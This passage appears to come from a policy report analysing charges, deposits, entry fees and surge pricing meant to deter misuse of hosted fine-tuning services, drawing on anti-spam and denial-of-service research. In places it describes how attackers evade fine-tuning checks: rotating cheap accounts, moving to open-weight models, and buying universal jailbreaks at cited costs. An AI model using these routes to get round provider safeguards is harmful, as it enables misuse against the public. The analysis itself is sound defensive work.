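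Singh and colleagues recommend their method against attackers who want profit, need many steps or attempts, and stand to gain less than $10,000. They acknowledge that it does little against someone who needs only one try, or an insider who already has access. Political activists may accept a loss to make a point. A state can spread the work over many machines, and they estimate that a network of 100 computers would cut the cost of an attempt to about a tenth of a cent, even with harder puzzles. Against such attackers, they see the extra cost mainly as a way to gain time for detection.

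A fine-tuning service has the same gaps. Someone with a proven method that the checks catch only 5% of the time expects to pay about one block charge for every 19 successes, so deterring them from a $10,000 gain would take a charge of $190,000. Even at a detection rate of 56.2%, about 44% of attackers who go ahead get through on the first attempt and never pay the charge. Someone who needs only one success and is willing to gamble may therefore try despite poor average returns. Unlike a charge collected afterwards, a deposit of $7,800 would at least turn away attackers who cannot raise the money.

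Providers are also likely to misjudge what an attack is worth. Pau (2013), in *Botnet economics and devising defence schemes from attackers' own reward processes*, studied attacks on an internet casino by people who controlled networks of hijacked computers. The casino estimated that an intruder could take at most about $2,800 in 24 hours, yet attackers were reportedly renting access to one another for around $50,000. Pau suggests that attackers sometimes earn income from one another as well as from their targets. This is one case with limited data, and Pau left the attackers' costs out of the model because no figures existed. But a provider that set a block charge by guessing what one criminal could do with a fine-tuned model could set it too low if that criminal can also sell access to others.

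The provider has some control over V, however. If it monitors use and shuts down a harmful model early enough to halve the attacker's gain, the charge needed for deterrence also halves, from $7,800 to $3,900.

### The outside option

An attacker who gives up on one service may try another. Pau describes earlier work in which attackers switch targets once they expect to gain more from another target than from carrying on, after allowing for the cost of switching. Moving a dataset between fine-tuning services costs little, so a charge at one provider may just send attackers to a competitor that gives refunds. Honest customers can also switch, and they have more to fear from a large charge because some cannot predict when their data will fail. The same work found that well-protected targets should advertise their security, since attackers cannot otherwise tell them from weak ones. Likewise,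 a block charge can deter only people who know about it before they start.

Even if all providers imposed the same charge, attackers could still download an open-weight model and train it on their own machines. They would go through no data check or model evaluation, so nobody could charge them for failing one. The Microsoft update that announced the general release of GPT-5 fine-tuning also added two open models, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi 2.6, to the company's catalog.

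This makes attackers easier to drive away but reduces the benefit of doing so. Suppose a fine-tuned hosted model is worth $10,000 to an attacker and one they train themselves is worth $9,000 after costs. The charge only has to outweigh the $1,000 difference, so about $780 is enough at a detection rate of 56.2%. But the attacker then trains their own model and keeps 90% of the attack's value. Raising the charge to $7,800 would have no further effect on this attacker, while honest customers would pay ten times as much.

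Attackers who only want answers that a model should refuse to give don't need fine-tuning if they can jailbreak an ordinary chat model. Timm and colleagues spent about $58 for each universal jailbreak they found against Grok 4.5 and $278 for each one against Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that if one existed, finding it would cost at least $14,200. Their figures assume an attacker with their own testing tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would pay. A developer that sets a high block charge for fine-tuning a well-defended model gains little against someone who can get the same answers elsewhere for $58. The charge protects only against misuse that requires the hosted model, and that model's advantage over the alternatives shrinks whenever a better open-weight model appears.

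## Email postage: calculations and laboratory tests of a uniform price

A block charge relies on the provider's checks to decide who pays. In the 1990s, computer scientists who wanted to stop spam proposed a simpler system in which every sender would pay the same small price for every message. Nobody would have to decide which messages were spam, because a price ordinary people hardly noticed would ruin someone sending millions. Other researchers later tested this reasoning against spammers' finances and real users' email habits. Their figures are much more complete than any available for fine-tuning.

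### Paying in computing time

In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed that the sender's computer solve a moderately hard puzzle before the recipient's computer accepts a message. This is proof of work, in which the sender spends computing time instead of money. They did not want monetary postage because they thought a note between friends shouldn't cost as much as a stamp and that fees could lead people to use email too little.

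The puzzle has to be much harder to solve than to check. In Dwork and Naor's example, solving it takes 10 seconds and checking it takes a hundredth of a second. Solving a thousand puzzles must also take about a thousand times as much computation as solving one, since otherwise bulk senders would do less work per message. The puzzle depends on the message, the recipient and the time, so a spammer can't solve it once and attach the answer to every message.

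To solve one of their puzzles, the sender finds a square root in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after reaching a large prime, as hours do on a clock. With a prime of the length they suggest, this takes roughly a thousand multiplications. The recipient checks the answer by squaring it, which takes one multiplication.

Adam Back proposed a similar system, hashcash, in 1997 without knowing of this work. *Hashcash* (Back, 2002) describes a puzzle based on a hash function, which turns any text into a random-looking string of bits. The sender combines the recipient's address with a number, hashes the result, and keeps changing the number until the hash begins with enough zeros. The fastest known method is trial and error. Each extra zero doubles the average number of tries, so 20 zeros take about a million. The recipient needs only one hash to check the answer, and keeps a record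 of past answers so that nobody can reuse one.

If senders must solve a computing puzzle to send an email, those with fast machines spend less time on it. In 2004, a puzzle that took 10 seconds on a good desktop computer could take more than an hour on a handheld one. In *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam*, Dwork, Goldberg and Naor worked on puzzles whose solving time depends on memory speed, which varies less between machines than processor speed does. With the best of these puzzles, the slowest machine took about four times as long as the fastest.

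Dwork and Naor's scheme let some senders avoid solving a puzzle for each email. Recipients could list friends and mailing lists whose messages needed no puzzle, and an approved bulk sender could pay a fee to an authority that knew a secret shortcut. But a scheme without exemptions would be easier to run and harder to cheat, and researchers studied that simpler scheme most closely.

### How hard the puzzle must be

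Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how much computing a sender would have to do for each message. They presented a first version in May 2004 and corrected an arithmetic mistake in September. The figures here are the corrected ones unless stated otherwise.

The calculation began with the volume of legitimate email. People were sending about 72 billion emails a day, of which 65% were spam, so about 25 billion were legitimate. Excluding mailing lists, that came to about 60 messages a day for each of some 260 million computers.

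They then worked out how much a spammer has to earn. A basic $500 computer that lasts a thousand days costs 50 cents a day. Electricity adds 25 cents, and the internet connection adds up to another 25. A spammer who runs 100 machines and wants to make a profit of $100 a day needs another dollar from each, so every machine has to bring in $2 a day.

At the time, spammers could charge advertisers about 0.005 cents per message and still make a small profit. At that rate, a machine had to send 40,000 messages a day to bring in $2. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a puzzle that took 2.2 seconds per message would have kept the machine below 40,000 and made the business unprofitable.

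However, the going rate wouldn't stay at 0.005 cents, because harder puzzles would drive out the least profitable spam and the remaining advertisers could pay more for each message. Spammers had once charged as much as 0.1 cents per message. At that price, with about 0.003% of messages leading to a sale, an advertiser would spend $33.33 on spam for each sale. Laurie and Clayton thought some could afford it, since a mortgage lead was worth $50 and one company sold fake medicine for $59.95 that cost $2.50 to make. At 0.1 cents per message, a machine needs to send only 2,000 messages a day to bring in $2, so the puzzle has to take 43.2 seconds, about 20 times as long as at 0.005 cents.

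Laurie and Clayton use "headroom" for the ratio between the sending limit that would stop spammers and the number of messages an average honest machine sends. A limit of 2,000 messages and an average of 60 give an apparent headroom of 33. Laurie and Clayton divided this by four because spammers would buy faster machines than the ones honest people already had. The result was about 8, and they would have liked many thousands.

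CompuServe, an early commercial online service, had already charged money for email. A former customer recalled in ACM Queue that it charged 5 cents per 1,000 characters for internal messages and at first 15 cents per 1,000 for messages to the internet. Little spam came from CompuServe even after spam became common elsewhere. That fits the calculation, since 15 cents is 150 times the highest rate that spammers had charged. But CompuServe also had other rules on sending, and spammers could use a cheaper service, so its experience is weak evidence of whether postage would reduce spam overall.

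### Spammers who use other people's computers

The calculation so far assumes that spammers buy their own machines. By 2004, many were sending through computers they had hijacked with viruses. The owner of a hijacked machine pays for the hardware and electricity, so a puzzle costs the spammer almost nothing. A virus could also solve puzzles in the background without slowing the machine enough for the owner to notice.

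A puzzle can still limit how many messages each hijacked machine sends. Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers controlled a million machines and set a target of one spam message for every hundred legitimate ones, or 250 million spam messages a day. Meeting that target would limit each hijacked machine to 250 messages a day, about four times average honest use, so each puzzle would have to take 346 seconds.

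That headroom assumes that spammers control only one million machines. One antivirus company estimated that the MyDoom virus alone had infected that many, but the infection rate at a large British internet provider implied three million worldwide. If spammers controlled three million, the limit would fall to 83 messages a day, less than one and a half times average use. If they controlled one million but the target was one spam message per thousand legitimate ones, the limit would be 25 a day, too few for the average legitimate user to send all their mail.

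### Testing the limits on real senders

Because averages hide the heaviest senders, Laurie and Clayton examined one weekday's records for about 50,000 customers of the British provider. They excluded one customer whose machine a spammer was exploiting, four with virus infections and 145 whose faulty settings sent messages in loops. The remaining records show how many honest senders each limit would obstruct.

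| | Spammers buy machines | Spammers hijack a million machines |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit for a spammer's machine | 2,000 messages | 250 messages |
| Time per puzzle | 43.2 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Computing time for 60 honest messages | 43 minutes | 5 hours 46 minutes |
| Headroom | 8 | 4 |
| Honest senders obstructed, by daily use | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Honest senders obstructed, by hourly use | 5% | 13% |

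The computing times apply to a fast machine, and a slow one could need four times as long.

A daily share of 1.56% is 780 people or businesses among one provider's 50,000 customers. Some were running mailing lists, which Laurie and Clayton had already exempted. Others were probably businesses that had to send many individual messages, such as order confirmations.

The hourly figures are much worse because a spammer's machine can solve puzzles around the clock, while many people switch on a computer, write several messages and expect them to go out immediately. A limit of 250 messages a day is about 11 an hour. The 13% of senders who went over the hourly limit would often face only a delay, since a computer left running could finish the puzzles later, but someone over the daily limit would fall further behind every day.

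The test covers one provider on one day and treats each sender address as a separate machine, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. But the result doesn't depend much on them, because most senders (about 93.5%) were below the average of 60 messages a day and a small minority sent far more. A uniform price that the typical user barely notices can therefore be prohibitive for the heaviest honest users.

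### A lower price for senders with a clean record

Back objected that the calculation left out schemes that require proof of work only for a first contact between strangers. In a mailing-list reply, *Proof-of-work analysis*, Laurie (2004) answered that the calculation was meant to test pure proof of work. He said other schemes might change the result but would bring many complications. Laurie and Clayton's first version had concluded that proof of work would not solve the spam problem, but the corrected version claims only that a simple scheme, with a puzzle on every message, is not viable.

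*When Proof of Work Works* (Liu and Camp, 2006) proposes that senders solve a computational puzzle whose length depends on their record. Newcomers solve a 350-second puzzle for each message. After 14 messages without detected spam, the puzzle drops to 10 seconds. If a filter flags a message as spam, the sender gets the 350-second puzzle again for the next 14 messages.

Liu and Camp had some reason to distrust new senders. The email security company CipherTrust had found that about 30% of email came from internet addresses it had not seen before, and that more than 95% of that email was malicious. A high price for new senders would therefore fall mainly on spammers and hijacked machines.

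In a simulation, the filter caught 99% of spam and wrongly flagged 1% of honest messages. Spammers spent an average of 349 seconds per message, and honest senders spent 52. Liu and Camp used figures from the first version of Laurie and Clayton's paper, with 75 honest messages a day and a 50-second puzzle for spammers who buy their own machines. Using the older figures makes little difference to the longer puzzle time, because the calculation for hijacked machines gives 346 seconds in both versions.

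The average computing time for honest senders is surprisingly high for a scheme in which a clean record reduces the time to 10 seconds per message. This is because each mistake by the filter increases the time required for the next 14 messages, adding about 82 minutes in total. With a 1% false positive rate, about 13% of an honest sender's messages require the longer time. The reported average appears to leave out a newcomer's first 14 messages. If they are included, an honest newcomer's first hundred messages take about 96 seconds each on average.

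Honest senders would therefore do more work on average than under the uniform 43.2-second puzzle, which Laurie and Clayton had already found too much for some of them. In return, they would be protected from hijacked machines without having to solve a 346-second puzzle for every message. Spammers would do nearly seven times as much work per message as honest senders, which is far better than requiring equal work from both, but far less than the difference of many orders of magnitude that Laurie and Clayton thought proof of work would need.

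*Proof of Work can Work* (2006), an earlier version of the proposal, gradually varied the computing time required for each message with the sender's reputation. It reported an average of only 13 seconds per message for an honest sender's first 525 messages in a week, which can't be right because the scheme's minimum was 50 seconds.

The two-price scheme can work against spammers even with weak detection. With the same settings, a filter that caught only 30% of spam would still leave about 99% of a continuous spammer's messages at the high price, because at least one of the previous 14 would almost always have been caught. False positives matter much more than missed spam, because honest senders pay for each one.

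But requiring more computing time from senders of spam depends on a spam filter, and a filter that catches 99% of spam could delete it instead. The extra requirement helps only where deletion is too drastic or where the filter misses a message. A wrongly flagged sender can still get later messages through by spending the computing time, and a spammer must spend it even on messages that the filter would have missed. The owner of a hijacked machine is also affected, because spam sent by a virus increases the computing time required for the owner's own mail.

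Liu (2007), in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work*, restated the proposal and asked why nothing like it had reduced spam in practice. One possible reason was low adoption, which Liu guessed was well below 60%. The calculations assume that everyone uses the system at once, but a recipient who insists on solved puzzles when few senders supply them will lose a lot of legitimate mail. Reputation pricing also requires somebody to keep the records. Microsoft was developing a system, Penny Black, that used a central server for this, but Liu doubted that competitors would let Microsoft see whom they were writing to.

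### What people did when messages cost money

These calculations only predict how a sender would respond to a price. Sunder, Cronin and colleagues (2002) observed people in two laboratory experiments with email postage, reported in *Markets for Attention*. Kraut, Sunder and colleagues (2005) discussed the results again in *Pricing Electronic Mail to Solve the Problem of Spam*, a longer treatment of spam.

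According to Yale Daily News, groups of participants, including some Yale undergraduates, worked on an electronic crossword and earned money for correct answers and for speed. They could email one another questions and answers. Some paid a flat rate for email, while others paid a small amount for each message they sent.

People who paid per message sent fewer messages to fewer recipients, and read a larger share of the mail they received. They also earned less from the game, and Sunder thought the postage might be the reason. If so, the price discouraged messages that would have helped the group, as well as any that wasted time.

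The experiments also tested whether postage helps recipients decide what to read first, since a sender's willingness to pay more could reasonably suggest that a message matters. Participants did not treat postage as a sign of importance, so the price changed what senders did but did not help recipients choose what to read.

A later experiment found that charging for messages could improve results. In *Silence is Golden*, Charness, Cooper and Grossman (2015) gave teams of four a series of logic puzzles. One member filled in the grid and the other three sent advice by chat. Messages were free for some teams and cost one cent each for others. Each member earned $3 or $5, depending on the session, if the team solved a puzzle within nine minutes, so the charge was tiny compared with the reward.

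The number of messages still fell sharply. Teams that paid for messages did better on every measure, including the likelihood of finishing quickly. When messages were free, teams that sent more of them did worse, apparently because messaging interfered with their work.

Postage may have hurt in the crossword game and helped in the logic puzzles because extra messages were more useful in the crossword game. Crossword players needed answers from one another, while the person filling in the logic grid could often solve the puzzle without help. A uniform price reduces both useful and useless messages, so whether it helps depends on how many of the messages were useful.

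Charness and colleagues also noticed that people responded to the charge by putting many more suggestions into each message. The teams therefore benefited less than one would expect from the drop in messages.

None of these experiments included anyone playing a spammer. They are evidence of how a price affects ordinary users, who cut back on sending even when the amount at stake is trivial, but they don't show how someone whose income depends on sending email would respond.

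### What carries over to fine-tuning

Email postage is supposed to work because spam earns so little per message that a spammer has to send thousands, while an honest person sends dozens. On a fine-tuning service, an attacker may submit fewer jobs than an honest customer. An attacker expects to submit about 2.3 jobs to get one working model at the 56.2% detection rate of Egler and colleagues' auditing agent. An honest company that retrains its model every month submits 12 a year. In Laurie and Clayton's terms, the headroom is well below 1, and any uniform price would cost this company about five times as much as it would cost the attacker.

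Fine-tuning misuse also involves much larger sums than spam. Laurie and Clayton's spammer earns at most 0.1 cents per message, so a small cost can wipe out the profit. A uniform fee would have to be about $4,400 for every job, blocked or not, to deter the attacker who would gain $10,000 from a fine-tuned model and has no other costs. The company with 12 jobs a year would then pay more than $52,000. A block charge of $7,800 would deter the same attacker and cost the company less than $1,000 a year on average, if the checks wrongly block 1% of honest jobs at random. The email calculations are therefore a strong argument against deterring misuse with a higher training price, but a much weaker one against charging for blocked jobs.

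A block charge is closer to Liu and Camp's scheme than to postage, because it depends on detecting abuse. Their scheme can work with poor detection because a spammer gains almost nothing from getting one message past the filter. The spammer must keep sending, which gives the filter thousands of chances to catch a message. A block charge lacks this advantage, since an attacker who gets one fine-tuning job past a provider's checks may already have what they wanted.

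The case for charging newcomers more is also weaker for fine-tuning than for email. CipherTrust's 95% figure referred to internet addresses that had never sent mail before, most of them probably hijacked machines. No comparable figure is known for new fine-tuning customers, most of whom may be honest firms trying the service for the first time. In that case, a high opening price would fall mainly on honest firms.

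A price is easier to introduce for fine-tuning than for email. Email had no central seller, so a price required cooperation from senders, recipients and network companies worldwide. A fine-tuning provider already has customer accounts, payment details and a record of every job. It can charge money, so it doesn't need computing puzzles, and it can start immediately without anyone else's agreement. It can also vary the charge by customer or level of demand, or take a deposit.

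Laurie and Clayton advised anyone considering proof of work to ask how much money attackers can spend and how much they can steal. Their warning about stolen resources applies fully to fine-tuning charges. If someone fine-tunes a model through a hijacked account, the account's owner pays the block charge. A higher price would not slow this attacker, but a limit on the number of jobs per account would, as the 346-second puzzle would have slowed a hijacked computer.

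The laboratory results suggest that honest customers would respond even to a small block charge. Some would check their data more carefully before submitting it, but others might give up on jobs worth running, as the crossword players seem to have given up on useful messages. A flat charge per blocked job also gives customers a reason to combine several datasets into one job, much as some teams packed more advice into each message. If the provider rejects a whole job because of a few examples, each mistaken block will then stop more legitimate work.

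A provider could also copy the test on the British customers by applying a proposed charge to the jobs its checks blocked in a past month, then counting how many established customers would have paid it and how often. No provider is known to have published such a count. The average charge per customer would not be enough, because the email records showed that an average could look harmless even when a small group of honest users could no longer use the service normally.

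## Charges designed to spare honest users

If a service charges a flat fee for blocked jobs, honest customers pay it whenever the checks block their jobs by mistake. Economists and computer scientists have designed charges meant to take less from honest people: deposits that users get back after good conduct, charges on newcomers, and prices that rise only during an attack. They designed these for email, online communities and overloaded servers. Nobody is known to have tried any of them on a fine-tuning service, so how they would work there can only be inferred from theory. The calculations here use the earlier example of an attacker who would gain $10,000 from a fine-tuned model, with checks that catch 56.2% of malicious jobs and wrongly block 1% of honest ones.

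### Deposits

Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, proposed that strangers should post money, called an "attention bond", to send someone an email. The recipient sets the price in advance, and an email from a first-time sender is delivered only if the sender has posted at least that amount. After reading the message, the recipient decides whether to keep the money or return it, and nobody can overrule the decision. The recipient can then add a welcome sender to a list of people who need no bond.

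Senders know what they have written before anyone reads it, and a bond gives them a financial reason to act on that knowledge. If the recipient keeps a bond of φ with probability p, the sender loses pφ on average. With a $1 bond, a friend who has a 1% chance of losing it loses an average of one cent per message, while a spammer who has a 90% chance loses an average of 90 cents.

Loder and colleagues compared the bond with a perfect filter, which deletes every unwanted message and no others. The bond can still do better, because some unwanted messages benefit the sender more than they inconvenience the recipient. The filter deletes these messages, but the bond lets the sender pay for the recipient's time.

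For example, suppose a message is worth between 0 and 4 cents to its sender and between −4 and +2 cents to its recipient, with all values equally likely. Sending is free, and the recipient always keeps the bond. The formulas in the paper then give these averages for each message that someone could send:

| Rule | Share of messages read | Recipient's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 100% | −1.00 cents | 1.00 cents |
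| Perfect filter | 33% | 0.33 cents | 1.00 cents |
| Bond of 1 cent | 75% | 0 | 1.13 cents |
| Bond of 2.5 cents | 38% | 0.56 cents | 0.84 cents |

The bond that gives the sender and recipient the largest total gain equals the average harm to the recipient, which is 1 cent here. The recipient does better with a bond of 2.5 cents, halfway between that harm and the most a sender could gain. A recipient who is free to set the bond will therefore set it too high, and in this case that makes the total gain lower than with the filter.

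The bond also works better than a flat tax on every message in most of the cases that Loder and colleagues studied. Their model has two kinds of sender, and recipients who want mail from one kind, the other or both. A flat tax can reduce unwanted mail only by driving out all the senders of one kind, even though some recipients want their mail. Bonds can differ between recipients, so senders can use the amount to judge who is likely to want their mail. The tax can do better only if some recipients misrepresent their tastes, giving up mail they want to collect bonds from other senders.

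On a fine-tuning service, the provider would take the recipient's place, and part of the argument would no longer hold. Keeping a bond compensates the recipient for being disturbed, but a forfeited deposit does nothing for the victims of a harmful model. Recipients also can't be wrong about whether a message annoyed them, whereas a provider judges the risk to other people with checks that make mistakes. If those checks were perfect, the provider should block malicious jobs instead of taking deposits. A deposit would still make use of attackers' private knowledge, because they know their job is malicious when they decide whether to risk the money.

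A provider that keeps forfeited deposits also has a financial reason to find fault. Loder and colleagues give several reasons why a recipient might return a bond anyway, including reputation and competition for senders. Both apply to a provider with rivals, although customers can't easily see how often it keeps other people's deposits. Loder and colleagues also suggest sending forfeited bonds to a charity or the government. That would remove the provider's incentive without weakening deterrence, since the attacker loses the same amount either way.

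John Levine, who writes the blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice, raised practical objections in *Attention Bonds* (2008). PayPal then handled about 500,000 payments a day, and Levine estimated that requiring bonds on one email in a hundred would mean roughly a thousand times as many payments. Criminals could post bonds from fake banks, or trick people into writing to them and keep their bonds. Someone in a Ghanaian cybercafe might not have a bank account, and a two-dollar bond would be a large part of their spare income for the week. Bonds would also need a reliable way to identify senders, which Levine argued would allow more direct ways to fight spam, such as keeping records of senders' conduct.

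The cost of a payment system matters little to a fine-tuning provider, which already bills its customers. Users' poverty matters much more, because deterring the attacker in the example would take a deposit of about $7,800. The point about identity is also strong, because a provider that knows who its customers are can ban abusers for good. A deposit therefore adds most when the provider can't identify customers or when a ban would come after the damage.

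An honest customer's expected loss from a deposit of D is about:

D × (q + i × t)

Here q is the chance that the provider keeps the deposit by mistake, i is the yearly cost of the customer's money, and t is the number of years the provider holds the deposit. With a $7,800 deposit and a 1% chance of a mistake, wrongful forfeiture costs the customer $78 per job on average. The rest of the cost depends on how long the provider holds the money. For i, 10% might suit an established company, and 25% might suit someone who borrows on a credit card.

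| Time the provider holds the deposit | Cost of tied-up money at 10% | Total expected loss at 10% | Total expected loss at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $2 | $80 | $83 |
| 30 days | $64 | $142 | $238 |
| 90 days | $192 | $270 | $559 |
| 1 year | $780 | $858 | $2,028 |

A company that ran 12 jobs a year under one standing deposit would lose about $1,700 a year, $936 of it in wrongful forfeitures and $780 from having the deposit tied up. A block charge of the same size would cost the company only the $936, but the provider might never collect the charge from an attacker.

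Holding the deposit while the customer uses the model lets the provider require a smaller one. Suppose the provider discovers half of all harmful models before it has to return the money. The attacker then expects to lose 1.78 deposits for each successful model instead of 1.28, so a deposit of about $5,600 is enough. But if the provider holds it for 90 days, an honest customer loses about $194 on average, compared with $80 for a $7,800 deposit returned after a day.

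A long hold makes more sense against attackers whose data usually passes the checks. If the checks catch only 20% of their jobs, deterring them takes a $40,000 deposit with a short hold but about $13,300 with a long one. The honest customer's average loss is similar (roughly $410 with the short hold and $460 with the long one), but the long hold cuts the most they can lose by two-thirds. These figures leave out any mistakes the provider makes while monitoring use.

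### Newcomers and new accounts

Honest customers would pay less if the provider waived the charge for a first offense. But someone who can easily open new accounts can avoid the charge repeatedly by using a new account for each offense.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies this problem in online communities. In its model, members meet in random pairs and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two cheats get nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2 points, and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see the record attached to a name, but not who is using the name.

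If names are permanent, members can deter cheating by cheating anyone who cheated in the previous round. But a cheat who can get a new name for free can take the 2 points and come back as a newcomer. The community could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single offense, but then one troublemaker or one honest mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

A more robust solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues". Established members sometimes cheat newcomers, who put up with it because they will be treated better later. Friedman and Resnick give the example of eBay sellers who waited for a new buyer's check to clear but shipped at once to buyers with a good record. This discourages people from starting again under a new name, but it also hurts innocent newcomers. If a tenth of the members leave and are replaced each round, the average payoff falls from 1 point to about 0.95.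 Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement does much better in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes.

An entry fee replaces this distrust of newcomers. Once they have paid, members can trust them, because anyone who cheats and returns must pay again. But because people differ in wealth, a fee may keep out poor members without deterring the richest cheats. Friedman and Resnick also mention a forfeitable bond, which needs a central authority to judge behavior. They thought this a serious disadvantage on the internet, where people often distrust such authorities, but a fine-tuning provider already judges its customers' jobs.

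A provider could forgive an account's first blocked job by not charging for it, then charge more for each later one. This would spare most honest customers. If the checks make mistakes at random, a company with 12 jobs a year has an 11% chance of at least one block, but only a 0.6% chance of a second. A customer whose data fails the checks every time would still pay.

Even if nobody could open a second account, this policy would give every attacker one free attempt, with a 44% chance of success. A $7,800 charge on the second block would stop them from trying again, but no later charge would deter the first attempt.

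If accounts are cheap, an attacker can avoid the charges by opening a new account after each free block. At $5 per account, the attacker in the example expects to use 2.28 accounts and spend about $11. A new account would have to cost about $4,400 to deter the attacker from opening a second one. This is less than the $7,800 block charge because the attacker has to pay it before every new attempt, including the one that succeeds.

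People already use several accounts to get around limits on free AI services. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 513 open-source projects that repackage free access to chatbots and coding assistants for other uses. These projects offered 1,588 routes to a model, of which 304 (19.1%) could choose or rotate between accounts, letting a user draw on the free allowance of each. Of the 62 services whose terms were available, 35 restricted holding multiple accounts or claiming free allowances repeatedly. The study didn't cover fine-tuning, but it shows that terms of service alone are not enough to enforce a rule of one allowance per person.

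A fine-tuning provider could withhold the free block (a blocked job it doesn't charge for) until an account has completed, say, five successful jobs. An attacker could still qualify by training five harmless models, which would cost $600 at $120 per job. Honest newcomers would have to pay for blocked jobs, even though they are probably the most likely to submit data that fails the provider's checks.

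A gentler entry charge would be a nonrefundable training credit that customers must buy when they open an account. With a $120 credit, an attacker who switches accounts after each block would pay as much as under a no-refund policy, which is too little to deter anyone with much to gain. But an honest customer blocked once by mistake would lose nothing, because the credit would cover the next attempt.

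Giving a free block to each person, instead of each account, would make escalating charges much harder to avoid. Friedman and Resnick describe a system in which a trusted intermediary gives each person only one identifier for a given community. Encryption prevents the intermediary from learning which identifier belongs to whom, so members can remain anonymous but can't start again under a new one. A fine-tuning provider could more simply check each customer's identity or company registration.

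IJCAI-ECAI 2026, a large AI conference, tied a free allowance to named people. According to its *Call For Papers And Projects (AI And Social Good)*, the organizers charged $100 per submission but waived the fee if none of the paper's authors appeared on another submission. Researchers have little reason to evade this rule with a false name, because they want credit for their work. Someone fine-tuning a model for crime has no such reason to use their own name, so the provider would have to verify it.

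### Prices that rise during an attack

A provider that can't tell its customers apart could instead raise the price for everyone when jobs arrive unusually fast. *Bankrupting DoS Attackers* (Chakraborty, Islam and colleagues, 2022) analyzes such a price as a defense against denial-of-service attacks, in which someone sends a server so many requests that other people can't use it. Its LINEAR algorithm charges 1 unit for the first job, 2 for the second, and so on. The price returns to 1 when the server estimates that at least one honest job has arrived since the last reset.

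The server needs only an estimator, a method of approximating how many honest jobs arrived during any past period, and doesn't have to decide which jobs are honest. The estimator could count the jobs a classifier labels honest, or use traffic records from before the attack. When traffic is steady, a clock is enough. If an honest job normally arrives every ten minutes, the price can reset every ten minutes, and this works even when malicious jobs look exactly like honest ones.

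Suppose the price has just reset and 100 malicious jobs arrive before the next honest one. The attacker pays 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 units. The next honest user pays 101 if the clock has not yet reset the price. With a perfect estimator, the honest job would trigger the reset itself and cost only 1 unit. If the attacker sends 200 jobs, they pay 20,100 and the honest user pays at most 201. The attacker therefore pays about four times as much to double the honest user's price.

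Chakraborty and colleagues prove that this advantage holds in general. They count the defenders' cost as the fees that honest users pay plus one unit of server work for every job, honest or not. Let B be the attacker's total spending and g the number of honest jobs. If the estimator is accurate to within a constant factor, the defenders' cost grows no faster than:

√(B × (g + 1)) + (g + 1)

The square root appears because the attacker's total fees rise with the square of the number of malicious jobs. An attacker who spreads b jobs evenly among g honest ones sends b/g jobs between resets and pays about b²/(2g) in total. A budget of B therefore buys only about √(2gB) jobs. The server's work and the honest users' fees both grow roughly in proportion to that number. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that no other pricing algorithm with an equally accurate estimator can achieve a slower rate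 of growth.

In the simulations, the defenders' cost was close to 2 × (√(B × (g + 1)) + g). For the attack with 100 malicious jobs, that formula gives 203 units. The actual cost is 202, half of it the honest user's fee and half server work. When the attacker spent 10 million units, an estimator that could be wrong by a factor of about 32 raised the defenders' cost to 15.5 times what it was with an accurate one.

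The analysis counts fees only as a cost, as if users spent computing time instead of money. A fine-tuning provider that charged money would collect 5,151 units during that attack. It could also earn more by underestimating honest demand, because the price would reset less often. Chakraborty and colleagues leave self-interested servers and users to future research.

For fine-tuning, the provider could charge this price for each dataset submitted for a data check, starting at $1. A prober who submitted 100 datasets at once would pay $5,050, even if the checks missed every one. Honest customers would pay about $1 in quiet periods and more when many arrived together, perhaps after a new model's release, but the twentieth customer in a rush would still pay only $20.

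Surge pricing would hardly affect a patient attacker. Five datasets submitted together would cost 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = $15, but five submitted on different days would cost about $5. For those five separate attempts to cost $10,000, the ordinary price would have to be $2,000, and honest customers would pay it for every job. This would amount to a uniform price, which works very badly for fine-tuning.

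The attacker wouldn't have to wait long between jobs, either. A service with 10,000 honest jobs a month receives one about every four minutes, so the price would reset about that often. In OpenAI's example timeline, the data check alone takes 20 minutes, so someone who waits for each result before revising the dataset would already be too slow to trigger a surge. Only people who submit many datasets in parallel, to save time or because they have automated the search, would pay the higher price.

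A similar price could apply to opening accounts. *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn* (Gupta, Saia and Young, 2020) describes a system called Ergo, in which joining costs 1 unit plus 1 for each account opened recently, meaning within about the usual gap between honest sign-ups. Members must also pay 1 unit from time to time to stay. As with LINEAR, the cost to honest users during a large attack grows with the square root of the attacker's spending. Ergo would make it expensive to open hundreds of throwaway accounts at once, which would help protect a free first block from a flood of probes. But the attacker in the example needs only two or three accounts and could open them a day apart at the normal price.

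Tor, a network that hides its users' identities, has used a computing puzzle since August 2023 to protect onion services, which are websites and other services reached through the network. *Introducing Proof-of-Work Defense for Onion Services* (pavel, 2023) describes the puzzle as switched off in normal conditions. During an attack, it starts at 5 to 30 milliseconds of work per connection and can rise to about a minute. According to the Tor Project's specification, the required effort rises when requests pile up and falls to zero when the queue stays short.

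Lee, Kim and Kang (2025), in *Onions Got Puzzled*, found that an attacker could turn this defense against honest users. For a couple of dollars an hour, the attacker could raise the puzzle's difficulty for everyone. Most legitimate users then still had no connection after 60 seconds, compared with a typical wait of about 10 seconds without an attack. The attack cost less than a hundredth as much as the ordinary flood that the puzzle was meant to stop. Lee and colleagues proposed a new rule for setting the difficulty and reported the weakness to Tor's developers, who acknowledged it.

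LINEAR should be harder to abuse in this way, because an attacker who wants honest users to pay about $100 has to spend about $5,000 after every reset. Tor's anonymity also prevents a service from promptly telling each visitor the price, but a fine-tuning provider could quote each customer a price before accepting a job. A customer who saw $101 instead of $1 could then wait a few minutes for it to fall.

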